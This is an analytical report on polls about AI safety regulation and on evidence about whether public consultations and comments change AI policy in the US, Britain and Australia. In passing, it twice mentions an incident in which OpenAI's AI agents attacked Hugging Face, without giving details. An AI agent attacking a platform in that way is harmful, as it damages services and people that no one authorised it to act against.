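| Testing before release | Support for a bill requiring safety tests of the most powerful systems | 71% support, 13% oppose | AI Policy Institute |
| Compulsory review | Must companies submit their most advanced models for government review before release, or may they choose? | 65% must, 22% may choose | AI Policy Institute |
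| Formal review before wide release | A process similar to the one for new drugs, or light-touch oversight? | 68% formal review, 20% light touch | AI Policy Institute |
| Power to block | Should the federal government be able to block a system found to pose a risk? | 80% support | Verasight |
| Public reports | Should companies have to publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems? | 89% support, 11% oppose | Verasight |
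| Independent standards | Should companies have to meet them, even if this slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Self-regulation | Should companies or the government set safety standards and check compliance? | 24% companies, 62% government | AI Policy Institute |

Support for testing hardly depends on party. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 72% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans backed the testing bill.

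Support for licensing is harder to measure. The drug-style review comes closest, but the question left out what would happen to a model that failed. A power to block is closer to Anthropic's proposal than to a licence. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports a YouGov poll that found 71% support in Britain for a "licensing regime". This is weak evidence, because ControlAI campaigns for licensing and people may understand the word in very different ways.

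The AI Policy Institute's survey measured views on liability only indirectly. In it, 78% of voters preferred compulsory safeguards, while 8% preferred to hold users solely responsible for illegal activity, with no extra regulation for developers. Most voters evidently don't want developers to escape responsibility altogether. But because the alternative offered was safeguards, the survey doesn't show whether people would prefer a negligence standard, strict liability or compulsory insurance.

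### Whom do people trust?

Few Americans want to rely on AI companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. In Verasight's survey, 43% thought the rules that companies have proposed for their own industry were mainly designed to benefit the companies, while only 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore can't expect much credit from the public for asking Parliament or Congress to regulate them.

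Many Americans also doubt the government's ability to regulate AI. In a February 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 adults, 59% lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% lacked confidence in the government to regulate it effectively, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). CBS News similarly reports that nearly two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate uses of AI, though its article doesn't give the sample or question wording.

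People's confidence in government regulation seems to have depended partly on who was in office. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Democrats without confidence in it rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in 2026, after the presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Among Republicans, that share fell from 70% to 61%.

Many people seem to favour independent oversight. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a 2025 Gallup survey in which 72% wanted independent experts to test AI products, and 89% of Verasight's respondents supported outside review before deployment. But when Verasight asked who should generally have the final say in a dispute over safety, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies, and 35% weren't sure.

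### How the question changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute asked the same voters twice about a temporary ban on building systems more powerful than today's. It described the ban in almost identical words each time but changed the alternative:

| Alternative to the ban | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation of developers | 63% | 17% |
| Compulsory safety and security measures | 21% | 66% |

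A majority of voters (63%) preferred a ban when safeguards were not an option, but 66% preferred something milder once safeguards were offered, so a campaigner and a company could each truthfully cite a majority. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the 63% more as opposition to leaving AI unregulated than as support for prohibition. That seems right, since most supporters of the ban abandoned it when they could choose safeguards.

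The prospect of slower progress doesn't seem to put many people off AI regulation. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent standards even though the question mentioned slower progress. Gallup's question mentioned it too, and 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security.

Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents considered it important to stay ahead of China, while 81% put safety before innovation. A respondent could give both answers, so the poll doesn't show which goal people would give up if the two conflicted.

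A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended four days before Quinnipiac's began asked people to choose which mattered more. Safe and responsible development was picked by 73%, and staying ahead of the rest of the world by 23%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. British opinion was less one-sided. Parker reports that 38% agreed that keeping up with other countries was important "even if this means lighter rules".

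The Reuters/Ipsos choice is a little loaded, because hardly anyone wants to vote against being safe and responsible. It also leaves people to imagine what falling behind would mean. The AI Policy Institute's question about shared international standards was more explicit, and mentioned the objection that China would continue without restrictions. Support was 55%, among the lowest for any safety measure in the survey. The objection may have put people off, or they may have liked the policy less.

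Statements that people can only agree or disagree with are less informative. For example, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it, but the statement included no argument against waiting, and people tend to agree with anything that sounds reasonable. Some of the 89% who supported disclosure in Verasight's survey may not have a firm view. Supporters and opponents add up to 100%, so nobody in those results is undecided, but many people in the same survey said they were unsure when a question gave them that option.

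Results for smaller groups are also less reliable than the totals. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, concern about AI was lowest among voters under 35 and highest among those over 64. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports nearly the reverse from an AP-NORC poll, in which people under 30 were more concerned than those over 60. The questions differed, but a politician would still learn little about what young people think from comparing the two polls.

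### What if people hear the arguments first?

Most people who answer a poll have only a few seconds to think about each policy, but the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation informs its respondents first. In the summer of 2025, it recruited 1,202 American adults from opt-in panels and briefed them on proposals before Congress, then gave them arguments for and against each one. Experts from both sides had checked the material.

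One proposal would require AI that makes important decisions about people, for example in healthcare, hiring or welfare, to pass a government test for bias, security flaws and possible breaches of regulations before anyone could use it. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), between 59% and 69% of respondents found the arguments against regulation convincing, including that caution would hurt innovation. Between 77% and 84% found the arguments in favour convincing.

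In the end, 79% favoured the test, close to the 81% in a similar survey the year before. Participants also supported government audits of AI already in use (78%) and a requirement that companies tell the government, on request, how they trained their AI (74%).

Many people supported regulation while accepting that it had a drawback, so their support can't simply be due to not having heard the arguments against it. The results don't show how many people the briefing persuaded, because that would require a comparison with people who hadn't read it. The response rate was also only 7.9%, far below that of the British survey.

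Participants in the Maryland survey read the arguments alone, whereas the 40 Americans in Baobao Zhang's 2023 citizens' assembly questioned experts and argued with each other. Both groups considered AI in areas such as healthcare more than frontier models. No government was obliged to reply to either exercise. Shortly before the survey, the White House published an AI Action Plan that took the opposite position to the majority of the survey's participants.

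### Where the public and the respondents differ

The public has been more willing than most organized respondents to make safety duties compulsory. In the UK's 2023 consultation, for example, only a few respondents asked for measures such as licensing. Anthropic and OpenAI have since narrowed the gap by supporting some binding rules, which puts them closer to British public opinion than Google DeepMind or Meta are.

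The public and the commenters disagree more clearly about secrecy. Nine in ten Americans in the Verasight survey wanted companies to publish their safety-test results, but nobody who commented on the Commerce Department's reporting rule wanted the reports to be public. Verasight's question didn't mention that detailed results could help someone build a weapon, so a published summary without the dangerous details might satisfy most people on both sides.

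The AI Policy Institute's survey offers some indirect support for the 2023 YouGov poll in which Americans were warier of open weights than NTIA's respondents were. When asked to choose a priority, 71% wanted to keep powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintain the country's advantage, and 17% wanted to give developers freedom to innovate. A developer can't publish a model's weights and also keep them from a hostile government. However, the question didn't mention open models, and some of the 71% may not have connected their answer with publishing weights.

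The public is closer to the companies on state laws than the headline figures suggest. The AI Policy Institute emphasizes that 70% of voters want states to keep some authority to regulate AI, but this includes the 50% who would let states act only until Congress passes a law. Another 16% would bar states from regulating AI. If Congress legislates first, 66% of voters could therefore accept a single federal framework, which is what OpenAI wants.

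People also care about things that consultations on dual-use models barely cover. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. A consultation on biological weapons can reasonably leave out jobs, but officials would be wrong to assume that solving the weapons problem would satisfy the public.

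### Can the public judge technical rules?

The obvious objection to relying on polls is that most people know very little about the subject. Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. The survey took place during the suspension of Claude Fable 5, which the question presumably concerned, so many people knew little about even a dispute that was in the news.

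Ignorance can also lead people to demand the impossible. In Parker's poll, 89% agreed that AI products should stay off the market "until they are proved to be safe", even if this slowed things down. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) found that 76% of 2,000 American adults wanted companies to prove safety before release. No test can prove that a frontier model is safe, so a law requiring such proof would ban all of them. About half of American adults use chatbots, and many would be annoyed to lose them. Most people probably mean that companies should test their models thoroughly and hold back those that look dangerous, but someone still has to decide how much testing is enough.

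The reply is that how much risk to accept is a political choice. An expert may be able to estimate that releasing a model would raise the yearly chance of a serious attack by 0.1 percentage points. But experts can't determine from their knowledge of machine learning or virology whether the model's benefits are worth that risk, especially when an attack would also harm people who don't gain from the release. MIRI and NTIA disagreed about this kind of question when considering who should bear the burden of proof for open weights.

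The political choice depends partly on technical questions, because people can't sensibly accept or reject a risk without some idea of how large it is, and experts disagree about that too. Specialists would need to explain the range of estimates to citizens before anyone asked them what risk they would tolerate.

The British business committee would let ministers decide which harms are unacceptable. To help with that decision, citizens would need to be asked harder questions than whether safety is important, such as how many months they would wait for a model that speeds up medical research if the delay lowered the risk of a pandemic.

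## Do consultations change what governments do?

Asking people harder questions is worthwhile only if their answers can affect a decision. Aaronson and Moreno thought that none of the three governments they studied had changed its policy because of comments, but they concluded this early, at least for Australia. Several AI policies have since gone from draft to outcome, and political scientists have compared comments with the final text of thousands of older American rules.

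### What would count as influence?

A comment probably influenced a policy if:

1. the government changed its text after receiving the comment
2. the change matches what the comment asked for
3. nothing else explains the change better.

A change to a draft rule after a consultation is weak evidence that the comments caused it, because agencies rewrite much of their drafts anyway. Andrew Leahey reports in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Notice & Comment* that only a third of the obligations in proposed American rules survive to the final version. Fan and Yao used a different method on rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026) and found that nearly half stayed the same. On either figure, someone who asked for changes at random would often seem to get them.

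A final rule can also match public comments by coincidence. When the EPA defined which waters federal law protects, environmental groups organized huge letter-writing campaigns, and the final rule reflected what most of the letter writers wanted. But Balla, Beck and colleagues, in *Lost in the Flood*, see reasons to doubt that such campaigns work. The agency may have wanted the same rule from the start.

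The best evidence that a consultation changed a policy is specific. For example, one commenter suggests an unusual number, the number appears in the final text, and officials explain why they adopted it. Governments rarely provide all of this evidence.

Comments can influence a policy without leaving a trace in its text. They may persuade officials to keep a clause that others wanted deleted, or shape the policy before a draft exists. Naughton, Schmid and colleagues, in *Understanding commenter influence during agency rule development*, looked for this early influence in 36 transport rules that began with a request for views and drew almost 500 comments. They argue that early commenters help set the agenda. NTIA's 2024 request on open weights came at a similar stage, which is one reason its effect is hard to measure.

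### How often do comments change American rules?

Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. According to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), he found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies wanting a record that will stand up in court.

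His results suggest that how often officials mention a comment is a poor measure of its influence. NTIA's many quotations from the comments on open weights show that its staff read them, but not that the comments persuaded anyone. The remaining third of citations isn't a success rate for commenters either, because agencies don't cite every comment they receive.

More encouragingly, *When Will They Listen?*, a study of economically important rules, reports that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests for clearer wording succeeded more than half the time, but requests for a different policy succeeded significantly less often.

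Businesses may also have more influence than other commenters. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters had an important influence on the final rules and that other commenters did not. Businesses had more influence when they submitted a larger share of the comments. None of the rules concerned AI, and they are now at least 25 years old, but the study is still the standard evidence that the comment process favours companies.

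Fan and Yao's newer study fits that picture less well. They looked at 36 EPA rulemakings and 70,075 comments, and treated each obligation, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, as a separate case. The EPA revised 69% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the others. The difference was much less certain when they compared obligations within the same rulemaking, with an estimate ranging from a slight fall in the odds of revision to almost a tripling. The overall gap may therefore exist because controversial rules change more as a whole.

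The EPA was about as likely to revise an obligation that someone had supported (68.3%) as one that someone had opposed (62.3%). If officials treated comments as votes, opposition should have led to more changes than support did.

Commenters addressed only 684 of the 12,243 proposed obligations. The agency revised roughly 6,300, so even if it had revised all 684, no commenter would have addressed about nine in ten of the revised obligations. That calculation probably understates the role of comments, because more than half of all comments to the EPA exist only as attached files, which organizations often use for their detailed letters, and Fan and Yao could include only 1,634 of those files.

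Officials seem to use comments mainly as a source of information. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, in which respondents valued comments with data and technical recommendations. If that holds for AI, officials are most likely to listen to people who supply evidence.

### Who supplies the evidence on AI?

To measure whether consultations change what governments do, Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "frontier model". The search returned 208 results, from which they chose 40 dockets (the files of individual consultations) across 10 agencies. Each docket had to be strongly related to AI and have led to a government response, such as guidance or a report.

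The dockets contained 13,698 comments. The researchers discarded 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, about 80% of them from individuals. They also removed nearly identical campaign letters, files without readable text, and documents appended to comments, leaving 2,664 comments.

Four researchers first marked 153 passages in six comments. They largely agreed on where each citation was and completely agreed on what kind it was. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracted the citations from all 2,664 comments, and the researchers marked another 101 comments to test it. The model found about 90% of the citing sentences the researchers had marked, and about 82% of the sentences it extracted were correct. For footnotes and reference lists, both figures were about 81%.

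Simple rules sorted most of the 26,540 cited sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. Another model, Claude Opus 5, searched the web to identify the rest. The researchers checked 623 of its most confident answers and found 620 correct. Software was less reliable at classifying the commenters. In a test, it chose the right industry code for 84 of 100 organizations, though a wrong code could still put an organization in the right broad group.

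The researchers then compared comments of equal length and accounted for some organizations responding to many consultations. The first column of figures below was calculated by multiplying each group's ratio by their estimate for businesses, which was about four citations in a comment of typical length.

| Commenter | Citations in a typical-length comment | All citations, relative to business | Research articles, relative to business | Legal sources, relative to business |
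|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 9.6 | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2 |
| Civil society | 9.3 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Businesses | 4.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The differences between the top four groups could be due to chance, so their order means little. The gap between those groups and business is much better supported. Trade associations, which often speak for companies, cited far more law than companies themselves did. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour, in which companies write informally and leave the legal argument to their associations.

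More than half of the 779 commenters in the self-citation analysis cited their own organization's work at least once, but the top 5% (38 commenters) made 54.8% of all self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society organizations, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. The type of organization is therefore a poor guide to whether a comment relies on its author's own work, so officials should look at the particular organization.

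Preprints, research papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, made up 41.9% of the citations to research, and this share did not differ reliably between groups. Of the distinct preprints cited, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Officials who ignored preprints would miss much of the recent work on a fast-moving technology, but using them means relying on results that other specialists may not have checked.

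#### What citations can't measure

The 40 dockets cover AI in general, so many of their subjects have little connection to biological weapons or model weights. One of the main statistical models lists only 26 dockets even though it uses all 2,664 comments, which may mean that the other 14 lost all their comments in the filtering. The sample also leaves out consultations that the government never answered, where comments had the least visible effect.

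A citation count also misses some of the most useful evidence. For example, a developer could tell officials how often its model gave working instructions for making a pathogen in unpublished tests. The developer would have no source to cite, but officials would learn more from that figure than from ten links to news articles. NTIA lacked this kind of evidence in 2024.

Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers" because these groups cite several kinds of source. Honest brokers widen the range of options for decision-makers, while "issue advocates", the researchers' label for businesses, narrow it. The data don't fully support these labels, because a campaign group can cite a statute, a journal article and a newspaper in support of one fixed demand, and the researchers did not examine how commenters used their citations. They acknowledge this, and that they couldn't measure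 how the evidence affected officials. Measuring that would require following particular policies from the comments to the outcome.

### NIST's guidance on misuse

Guidance on dual-use foundation models provides the clearest comparison between drafts. In July 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), a set of voluntary guidelines for developers. It published a second draft in January 2025.

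Commenters on the first draft asked for different things. Alan Chan and Anderljung, researchers at the think tank GovAI, wanted NIST to specify what counted as a dual-use foundation model. SIIA, the software trade association, wanted NIST to recognize that nobody could yet measure some misuse risks well, and to label practices "aspirational" where it could offer no technical guidance.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked for a way to report misuse after a model's release and for guidance on misuse that spreads through networks of AI agents. The second request looks farsighted now that OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face, in 2026.

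According to NIST, the second draft of its guidelines "includes changes based on the previous round of public comment" and two new appendices on applying them. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024, later updated) reports that the draft incorporated feedback from more than 70 experts.

Two organizations have claimed some credit for changes made after consultations. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy welcomed expanded guidance for other companies in the AI supply chain and noted several changes in line with its earlier feedback, such as more detail on timelines. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI, says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations.

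Both have an incentive to exaggerate, since advocacy groups want to show supporters that they get results. With so many commenters, several probably asked for the same changes, and no single group can prove that its letter made the difference. But this case is a strong test of whether the comments as a whole mattered. NIST wrote both drafts under the same president, so an election can't explain the changes, and it attributes some of them to the comments. The timelines also fit the finding in *When Will They Listen?* that agencies accept clarifications more readily than changes of policy.

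NIST wrote the guidance to carry out Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked five days after the second draft came out. NIST had invited comments on that draft until 15 March. Werner described the project as still active in August 2025, but NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version. The comments did change the draft, but the guidance was voluntary and there is little sign that they affected what developers do.

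### Australia's mandatory guardrails

Australia's case involved a much bigger decision. In September 2024 the government published a paper on mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. It offered three ways to put them into law:

- adapt existing laws one sector at a time
- pass framework legislation and amend existing laws to fit it
- pass a new AI act covering the whole economy.

The paper signalled that mandatory rules were coming, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, and drew more than 300 responses. It offered three options for making the guardrails law, so respondents who wanted no new law had to reject all three. Industry respondents warned that mandatory guardrails could hinder productivity and innovation.

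On 2 December 2025 the Australian government released a National AI Plan and decided not to go ahead with the guardrails "at this time". IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* reports that the government would instead rely on existing law, while a new AI Safety Institute would monitor and test AI and share information about the risks. *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* (Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall, 2025) calls this a major reversal.

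The decision matches what industry asked for and went against the direction of the government's own paper, which suggests that ministers had not made up their minds before the consultation. It doesn't show that the written submissions changed their minds, because several other explanations are plausible.

One possible explanation for the reversal is a change of minister. Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, points out that the guardrails had been the plan of Ed Husic, who was no longer industry minister by December 2025. A new minister can easily have different priorities, whereas a change of party can't explain the reversal because Labor governed throughout. Johnson writes that the government gave business what it wanted while also meeting some of the unions' demands about workers.

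Foreign politics may have mattered as well. ADM+S's *Australia's official plan for AI safety* notes that Australia abandoned the guardrails around the start of Trump's presidency. The government also wanted investment. The law firm MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan* describes a light-touch approach that seemed designed to speed up investment and innovation. Ministers who wanted to attract data centres might have dropped the guardrails even if every submission had supported them.

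The submissions could still have given ministers arguments for a decision they preferred on other grounds. Separating these effects would require the government to publish an account of which arguments it found convincing, and when. The government took more than a year to announce the decision, and private meetings or an election could have changed ministers' minds in that time.

### The US AI Action Plan

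The White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan in February 2025, received about 10,000 comments and published the plan that July. That was far more comments than NTIA or NIST had received, but this case is the hardest of the three to assess because the White House published no draft. Nobody outside the government can compare the plan with what officials would have written without the comments.

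The number of comments is also less impressive because most were probably short. Tran and colleagues' collection appears to include this consultation, since they downloaded comments from the website that hosted the responses. If it does, the Action Plan accounted for nearly three-quarters of the comments they started with. Only 3,246 comments in the whole collection were at least two pages long, so at least two-thirds of the Action Plan comments must have been shorter than two pages.

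Many of the short comments in the collection were form letters. Tran and colleagues reproduce two in which an animation artist and the owner of a small entertainment business complain, in almost the same words, that OpenAI and Google want special exceptions to copyright law. Removing one of these letters makes sense in a study of citations, but officials who did the same would lose a rough measure of how many people felt strongly enough to write.

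The administration had also chosen its direction before it asked for comments. In January 2025, an executive order made American dominance in AI the goal and directed officials to write the plan. Comments could still have influenced particular measures for reaching that goal. The plan supports open models, as most of NTIA's respondents had wanted in 2024, but this is weak evidence that comments influenced it. NTIA had already supported openness in its own report, and competition with China gave the White House another reason to do so.

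### Elections, lobbying and incidents

The 2024 American election affected these policies more than any comment did. Trump revoked Biden's executive order, which removed the main reason for both the Commerce Department's reporting rule and NIST's guidance. People who comment on a policy that rests on an executive order risk having their work undone when the president changes.

The effect of lobbying is hard to separate from the effect of comments, because the same organizations usually do both. Researchers have tried to address this by studying the late stage of rulemaking when the White House reviews an agency's draft. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) covers more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. Lobbying was associated with changes to the draft, and a change was more likely when only business groups lobbied. Haeder and Yackee found no such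 pattern for public interest groups.

*OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking* (The Regulatory Review, 2020) argues that the timing of the changes makes them easier to attribute to lobbying, since the president and his reviewers have by then had many chances to influence the draft. This is sensible, although a company might also lobby when it hears that a change is likely. The comparison with public interest groups is weaker, because they lobbied without business opposition in only a handful of cases.

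The same problem affects the EU's code of practice. Model providers commented in writing and also met the drafters separately, so we can't tell which produced a particular change.

Incidents can change policy faster than comments or lobbying. The Trump administration, which had favoured light regulation, set up a review of frontier models within months of Mythos Preview. In Britain, the attack on Hugging Face revived the question, already raised in the 2023 consultation, of whether voluntary commitments are enough.

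Earlier comments can still be useful, because a government that suddenly wants to act needs proposals that people have already worked out, and old submissions contain many. After an incident, legislators could easily put MIRI's 2024 request for prompt reports of dangerous changes into a bill. It would then be hard to say whether the comment or the incident had caused the new rule, though perhaps the incident determined when the government acted and the comment helped determine what it did.

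### Do the companies control the process?

Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who argues that showing a rule matches one group's preferences isn't enough to establish regulatory capture. An exemption for small developers, for instance, may help a company that lobbied for it and also be good policy.

The version of the argument most relevant to AI is what the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls "information capture", in which well-resourced participants gain an advantage by submitting more technical material than officials can check or opponents have the resources to answer. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which organized interests tended to send massive comments that seemed aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits. Frontier developers could do this particularly well because they have test results and computing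 data that nobody else can produce.

Yackee and Yackee's study of older rules and the research on White House review both support the suspicion that business does best from consultations. The strongest evidence against this is Tran and colleagues' finding that businesses cite fewer sources than universities, civil society groups or trade associations, which makes it hard to argue that companies are overwhelming AI officials with references.

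However, the study is a poor test of information capture as Wagner describes it. The researchers compared comments of equal length, which removed the effect of volume. They also excluded appended reports, where a company might put hundreds of pages of technical material. They conclude cautiously that there is little support for the idea that comments *alone* lead to capture, and add that industry has enormous advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.

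Fan and Yao's results also don't fit well with the idea that businesses simply control the outcome. Among the heavily discussed obligations, organizations made up most of the commenters on 87% of those that the EPA only edited lightly, but on 57% of those that it changed in substance. One might expect the reverse if organizations were getting their way. But this is weak evidence, because only 15 obligations were in the lightly edited group and the researchers had to guess from a comment's title whether an organization had sent it.

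Other research suggests that groups without much money can have an effect. In *Making Policy About Distributive Justice*, Judge-Lord (2022) compared 13,179 pairs of draft and final rules from 40 agencies. When groups raised concerns about who would bear the burdens of a policy, the final rules more often changed to address those concerns. He also found that agencies' procedures mattered, which suggests that a government can make itself more receptive to such arguments. In related work, *Policy Influence* reports little evidence that public pressure campaigns have influence, so good arguments may be more effective than large numbers of signatures.

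Political power doesn't guarantee a response either. *Why Comment?* (Kinnard, 2026) examines comments from members of Congress to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The commission responded more to high-quality comments than to those from powerful members such as committee chairs. This is a working paper about one agency, and it measures responsiveness by citations, which Love's work suggests overstate it.

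The AI companies also disagree among themselves. Meta and OpenAI took different positions on open weights, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave British MPs different answers about binding rules. Haeder and Yackee expected lobbying to be especially effective when groups agree, so these divisions should limit what the industry can achieve. When the large developers agree, for example on keeping their reports to the government confidential, officials have more reason to seek an independent opinion.

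Consultations may even make capture harder, because they let outsiders see and answer at least some of what companies tell the government. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) finds that the US administration has curtailed public participation in rulemaking in broad and new ways. For example, the White House released no public draft of its 2026 testing framework, so a biosecurity researcher who thought it was too weak would have had nothing to comment on.
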